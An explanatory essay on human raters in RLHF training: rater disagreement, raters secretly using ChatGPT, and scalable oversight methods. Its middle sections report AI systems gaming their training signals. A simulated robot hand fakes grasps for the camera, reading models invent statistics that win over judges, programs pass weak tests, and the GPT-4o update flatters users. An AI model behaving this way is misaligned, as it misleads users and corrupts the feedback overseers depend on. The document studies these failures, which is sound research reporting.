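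Dzieza's best evidence of plain error comes from Surge AI, which relabeled a Google dataset that sorted Reddit posts by emotion. Google had removed the context from the posts and sent them to workers in India. Surge's employees, who knew American internet culture, judged 30 percent of the labels wrong. "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" had been labeled as love. That label is hard to defend, but Surge sells labeling by people it describes as better qualified, so it had a commercial reason to find many errors, and its own employees decided what counted as one. These were also emotion labels, not comparisons of chatbot answers. Still, the example shows that errors can follow from a rater's background. Disagreement between countries might look like a difference in values when one group just didn't understand a joke.

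Surge's Edwin Chen also argues that some tasks have no majority answer. He told Dzieza that five people can't each write a joke and then combine the results. Five people can vote on which of two already written jokes is funnier, but the vote would only show which joke more of them liked. A model trained on many such votes might learn to tell jokes that nobody minds.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them more emotionally aware than liberals did. Helpfulness ratings didn't differ significantly by gender, politics or ethnicity,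 but people in their fifties gave lower ones than young adults did.

The prompts were about a contested subject, and the answers came from a model without safety training, so differences this large may not appear in everyday chatbot use. The researchers also found that people disagreed on 85 percent of the answers, but this counts a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale as a disagreement. Background explains only part of the disagreement. When rating toxicity, women agreed among themselves no more than men did, with an alpha of just 0.38 in both groups. A company that hired equal numbers of men and women would still have to decide how to handle disagreements within each group.

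One option is to keep raters' disagreements in the training data. Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on majority votes. Some of that advantage may have come from more data, since each answer had about three ratings on average and a majority vote reduces them to one.

Not every study finds differences between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people considered each of many everyday scenarios and chose which of two actions was preferable. All demographic groups chose the action that displayed a given trait about equally often. This is good evidence against large overall differences on such questions, but two groups can have the same average and still disagree about individual scenarios.

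A third possibility is that some raters have no real preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research. Philip Converse found in the 1960s that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. They seemed to have no settled opinion but answered anyway. Other people form a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. Sparrow's raters sometimes did something like this. Before seeing a reply, they said whether it ought to cite evidence from the internet. When they had said yes but Sparrow cited nothing, they changed their minds 51 percent of the time after reading its answer.

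Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two collections of ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing people at random would also flip some close verdicts, so the shift in the averages is probably the more important result. It shows that the inconsistent raters lean in a particular direction, because removing random noise would have left the averages roughly where they were. Collecting more ratings from the same people wouldn't correct that lean.

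Raters may also understand the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Each could be consistent and still constantly disagree with the other, and a clearer question would fix this. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer reflect stable preferences. Their argument applies mainly to judgments about harm, politics and emotional support, where raters' values also matter most.

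All three explanations are probably right for different comparisons. If an answer names the wrong author, someone who prefers it for its accuracy has made a mistake. Two people who disagree about whether a joke is demeaning may both have understood it. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need several ratings per comparison, repeated questions to the same rater and some information about who the raters are. Outsiders can rarely check any of this. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, the developers of major models almost stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Before that, Glaese and colleagues had published a full breakdown of Sparrow's raters, all of whom had degrees and spoke English as their first language, and 81 percent of whom were White.

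### Raters who use ChatGPT to rate

Dzieza describes a Kenyan annotator who stopped following the rules after a platform suspended his account. He now runs several accounts in several countries and uses ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes. When they spoke, he was having ChatGPT rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria.

Developers already use AI judges for some of this work, but they know which model they are using and can test it. Here the company was paying for a person's opinion and received ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI had already shaped with other people's ratings. Any preference particular to ChatGPT would enter the new chatbot's training data as a human one. If many raters used ChatGPT this way, they would agree more often and appear to have become more careful.

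Dzieza describes one annotator who pastes his tasks into a chatbot, so the reporting can't show how common the practice is. A survey might not either, since anyone who admitted to it could lose work. The annotator said he gets high marks for quality, which is believable. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants leave users in control of their own decisions, 468 people and OpenAI's model o3 rated the same 900 answers. On the alpha scale, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while the typical person's agreement with the average of the other people was 0.32. A vendor that checks its raters by comparing them with one another could easily mistake someone who pastes everything into a chatbot for one of its best workers.

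## What a chatbot learns from its raters' approval

Careful raters who agree with one another can still approve a wrong answer. Dzieza argues that this matters because raters reward what looks right to them, and RLHF makes a chatbot more likely to produce whatever they reward. When raters approve accurate answers, the chatbot may learn patterns that go with accuracy, or it may learn only the confident tone and expert vocabulary that accurate answers often have, and still get the facts wrong. Dzieza writes that sloppy ratings risk training models to be "even more convincing bullshitters."

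This can happen even if the raters make no mistakes. Suppose the accurate medical answers in the data usually cite studies. The reward model may then give a high score to any answer that cites studies, even if the studies are invented. Researchers can correct this by showing raters some answers with invented studies and training the reward model on the raters' rejections. That won't work if the raters can't tell that the studies are invented.

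Training can favor wrong answers if too few raters notice the errors. Suppose raters compare a plain, correct answer with a confident one that contains an error, and choose the correct answer only if they notice the error. If 60 percent notice it, the reward model learns to score the correct answer 0.41 higher. If only 40 percent notice, it learns to score the wrong answer 0.41 higher, and training makes answers like that more common. In the second case, taking the majority vote of three raters would make the problem worse, because the chance that at least two notice the error is only 35 percent.

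### The robot hand

Dzieza's example is a virtual robot hand from an early project by OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, a precursor to the one used to train ChatGPT. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games. They usually took three to five seconds to choose the clip in which "better things happen."

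The instructions told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip. The standard scoring for the robot tasks penalized large torques, or twisting forces, but the researchers dropped that penalty because a person watching a clip can't see torque.

The robot hand example comes from OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), not from the paper it accompanied. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to hold its manipulator in front of them, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

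Christiano and colleagues report a different failure in the game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the rallies went on forever. Anyone watching could have seen the problem, so asking raters for new comparisons during training was a good remedy. New comparisons wouldn't have fixed the robot hand, because raters would have kept approving of it until they had a better view.

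Human approval worked well where people could see what mattered. In the driving game Enduro, a program rarely passes another car by chance, so it has trouble learning from the game's score. Raters rewarded any progress toward passing, and the program trained on their choices did better than one trained on the score by a comparable method. A simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a formula for the same trick and got a less elegant flip.

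### Three minutes to judge an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether something like the robot hand happens with language. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who knew Python judged the models' work from before and after RLHF, without being told which was which. Readers had three minutes for each answer, and programmers had ten minutes for each program.

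For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because students in a trial run had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

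| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

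The models' answers became barely more correct. In the first row, people had only two options, and after RLHF they did worse than random guessing.

Training made certain kinds of answer more common, but the word "mislead" in the paper's title doesn't imply that the models meant to deceive anyone. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the version from before RLHF often produced nonsense or started arguing for one option and ended up defending the other. After RLHF the arguments were more consistent. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the person judging it cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, compared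 with 58.3 percent for the earlier model's attempt at the same problem.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates also rose for most people in every version of the experiment. But the programming result comes from only ten students and barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. The training reward in that task was also only a stand-in for human approval.

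The short time limit probably matters a lot, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Matteo Wong (2023), in *The Atlantic*, cites documents obtained by Bloomberg showing that Google's raters also had as little as three minutes for some tasks, and that they judged answers on subjects as serious as safe doses of medicine. Under the guidelines, raters did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" and could rely on what they knew or a quick web search, according to OnLabor's (2023) summary of Bloomberg's report.

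Giving raters more time may not be enough, though. The people whose judgments trained the first reward model for the reading task had no time limit, yet the language model trained with it still became more convincing without becoming more accurate. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem is what training rewards, not reinforcement learning itself.

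### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Wen and colleagues worked with small research models. In April 2025, OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT after updating GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

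The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a later account, which it called an early assessment, the company said it believed the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The clicks may be only part of the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data.

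The clicks came from users, not hired raters. A user who asks ChatGPT whether to quit a job may enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant, but a rater reading the same conversation has no stake in the plan and may have guidelines that discourage flattery. OpenAI doesn't say how much of its main reward signal came from hired raters, so we can't tell from this episode whether they were keeping sycophancy down. The episode does support Dzieza's broader argument that rewarding approval can train a chatbot to give people responses they like but shouldn't get.

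Some of OpenAI's human testers said the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts. The company later said this was "the wrong call" and that it would block future releases over such doubts even when the numbers looked good.

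Edwin Chen of Surge AI has made a similar complaint about public votes. In the December 2025 Unsupervised Learning podcast episode *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging*, he said that training models to do well on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is "basically optimizing for clickbait." Chen has a commercial interest in saying so, but Wen and colleagues' result with Chatbot Arena votes is consistent with his claim.

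### Helping people find the errors

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of judging work whose errors are hard to see. Dzieza notes that language models' bad answers used to look like gibberish but became harder to spot as the models improved. Google's launch of its chatbot Bard, for example, included a false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system.

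An astronomer would have been much more likely to catch that. Hiring experts is the most obvious remedy, but it's expensive. People in the industry told Dzieza in 2023 that an ordinary preference rating sold for about $1 and an expert one for $50 or more. Companies don't always pay for expertise, even on serious subjects. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a woman who rated Google's AI told *The Guardian* that she had to work faster while dealing with answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

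Experts find more errors than ordinary raters, but their choices still train a reward model, which may learn their vocabulary more easily than their knowledge. Dzieza and Field describe, in general terms, models that pass bar exams and then invent case law. They don't cite a study comparing expert and ordinary raters, so it's hard to say how much experts improve the result.

Another remedy is to give raters an AI assistant. Dzieza describes an experiment by Surge and Anthropic in which people answered questions about a long text with the help of an unreliable chatbot. This was meant to make them find the chatbot's weaknesses and reason their way to the right answer. In the resulting paper, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with the chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot or people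 alone.

OpenAI later trained a model to criticize other models' answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues reported that the model found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. It also flagged bugs that didn't exist, though less often when a person worked with it. This is strong evidence that raters miss errors and that AI can help find them. It is less clear whether AI helps with the most persuasive errors. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such assistance hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading mistakes.

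In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Akbir Khan and colleagues tried this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used. Only the debaters could read the passage. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the debaters' help. The people in Wen and colleagues' experiment heard only one side, so an opponent might have exposed some of the invented evidence. Debate should work best where a quotation can settle the question, as it often can in a reading test. It's less clear what an opponent could point to when the question is whether a poem is moving.

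Developers can also have an AI do the judging. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had an AI compare answers to harmful requests using a short list of written principles, then trained a reward model on its choices. People still compared answers for helpfulness. A written list is easier to inspect than thousands of raters' intuitions, but the AI applying it can also favor confident prose.

Principles also have to outweigh the other rewards during training. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI considered agreement with the Model Spec, among other things, when designing its rewards, but the update was still sycophantic.

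Companies that use AI judges still object when raters use AI without permission. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that multiple OpenAI contractors lost their work for this. Employees of data companies told Dzieza for *You Could Be Next* that they constantly fought to keep AI-written material out. Time pressure makes this harder. One worker had to write requests that a model couldn't handle, and her target time fell from eight hours to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to do the task.

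### Answers that a program can check

Dzieza also wrote in 2023 that when annotators teach a model to be accurate, it "isn't learning to check answers against logic or external sources." This was a reasonable description of RLHF, though Sparrow was a partial exception because its training included raters' judgments of whether web pages supported its answers.

The claim is now out of date for mathematics and programming, as Dzieza's later reporting explains. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned from large numbers of problems whose answers a program could check. A model tries a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Attempts that compare several approaches, or go back and fix a mistake, succeed more often, so the model learns to work that way. Going back to fix a faulty step is a way of checking an answer against logic. The program checks only whether the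 answer is right, so the reasoning doesn't have to convince anyone.

Automatic checks can fail too. The programming models in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned from an automatic check made up of two simple tests, which were a poor measure of whether a program worked. Aakash Sabharwal, an engineering executive at Scale AI, told Dzieza and Field that when training a model to send email, checking only that a message was sent isn't enough, because many other steps can go wrong.

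Most chatbot answers can't be fully checked by a program. A program can verify the total on a tax return but not whether a worried taxpayer would understand the explanation. For such work, developers have turned partly to rubrics, whose criteria still reflect what some person thinks a good answer contains. OpenAI says that when it chooses rewards it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. It then has to decide how much weight to give each reward. OpenAI already knew how to train on checkable answers, having released o1 the year before the GPT-4o update, but that didn't prevent the sycophancy. When a user asked for an opinion of their plans, there was no correct answer to check.

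### How much influence raters have

All this would matter less if ratings had little effect on the models, as Google has suggested. A spokesperson, Courtenay Mencini, told Wong in 2023 that ratings "do not directly impact or solely train our algorithms" and were one data point among many. In September 2025, Google told *The Guardian* (2025) that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models." OpenAI has emphasized that most of GPT-4's capabilities came from training on huge amounts of text, not from RLHF.

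Researchers outside the companies told Wong the opposite. Sasha Luccioni, of the AI company Hugging Face, called targeted human feedback "the single most impactful change" behind the quality of models at the time, and credited it with the improvement from GPT-2's clumsy emails to GPT-4's convincing essays. She and others said companies deliberately play down the raters' role. Sarah Myers West, of the research organization AI Now Institute, said this hides some of the most unpleasant parts of the technology, such as the hateful material people have to identify.

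Luccioni's example overstates the raters' influence, because GPT-4 was also much larger than GPT-2 and had learned from far more text. OpenAI is probably right that most of GPT-4's abilities came from pretraining, but raters could still have had a large influence on how it answered. OpenAI's contractors had preferred a small model trained on their ratings to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Wong also found the companies praising human feedback in their technical writing. OpenAI reported "large improvements" in GPT-4's accuracy after RLHF, and Google wrote in a blog post that making chatbots safer required learning from human feedback.

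Google's statements may be literally true, since in RLHF a rating affects the chatbot only through a reward model, which one could call indirect. Some of Google's raters may also have been testing finished systems, not producing training data. But in 2023 Google told Bloomberg that its raters used a sliding scale to provide "more precise feedback to improve these models," while again denying any direct effect on the models' output. The company hasn't published enough about its training to show which raters' work is used for training and which for testing.

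Ratings that a company uses only for measurement can still affect which chatbot the public gets. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update with users before its release, and released it because those users liked it.
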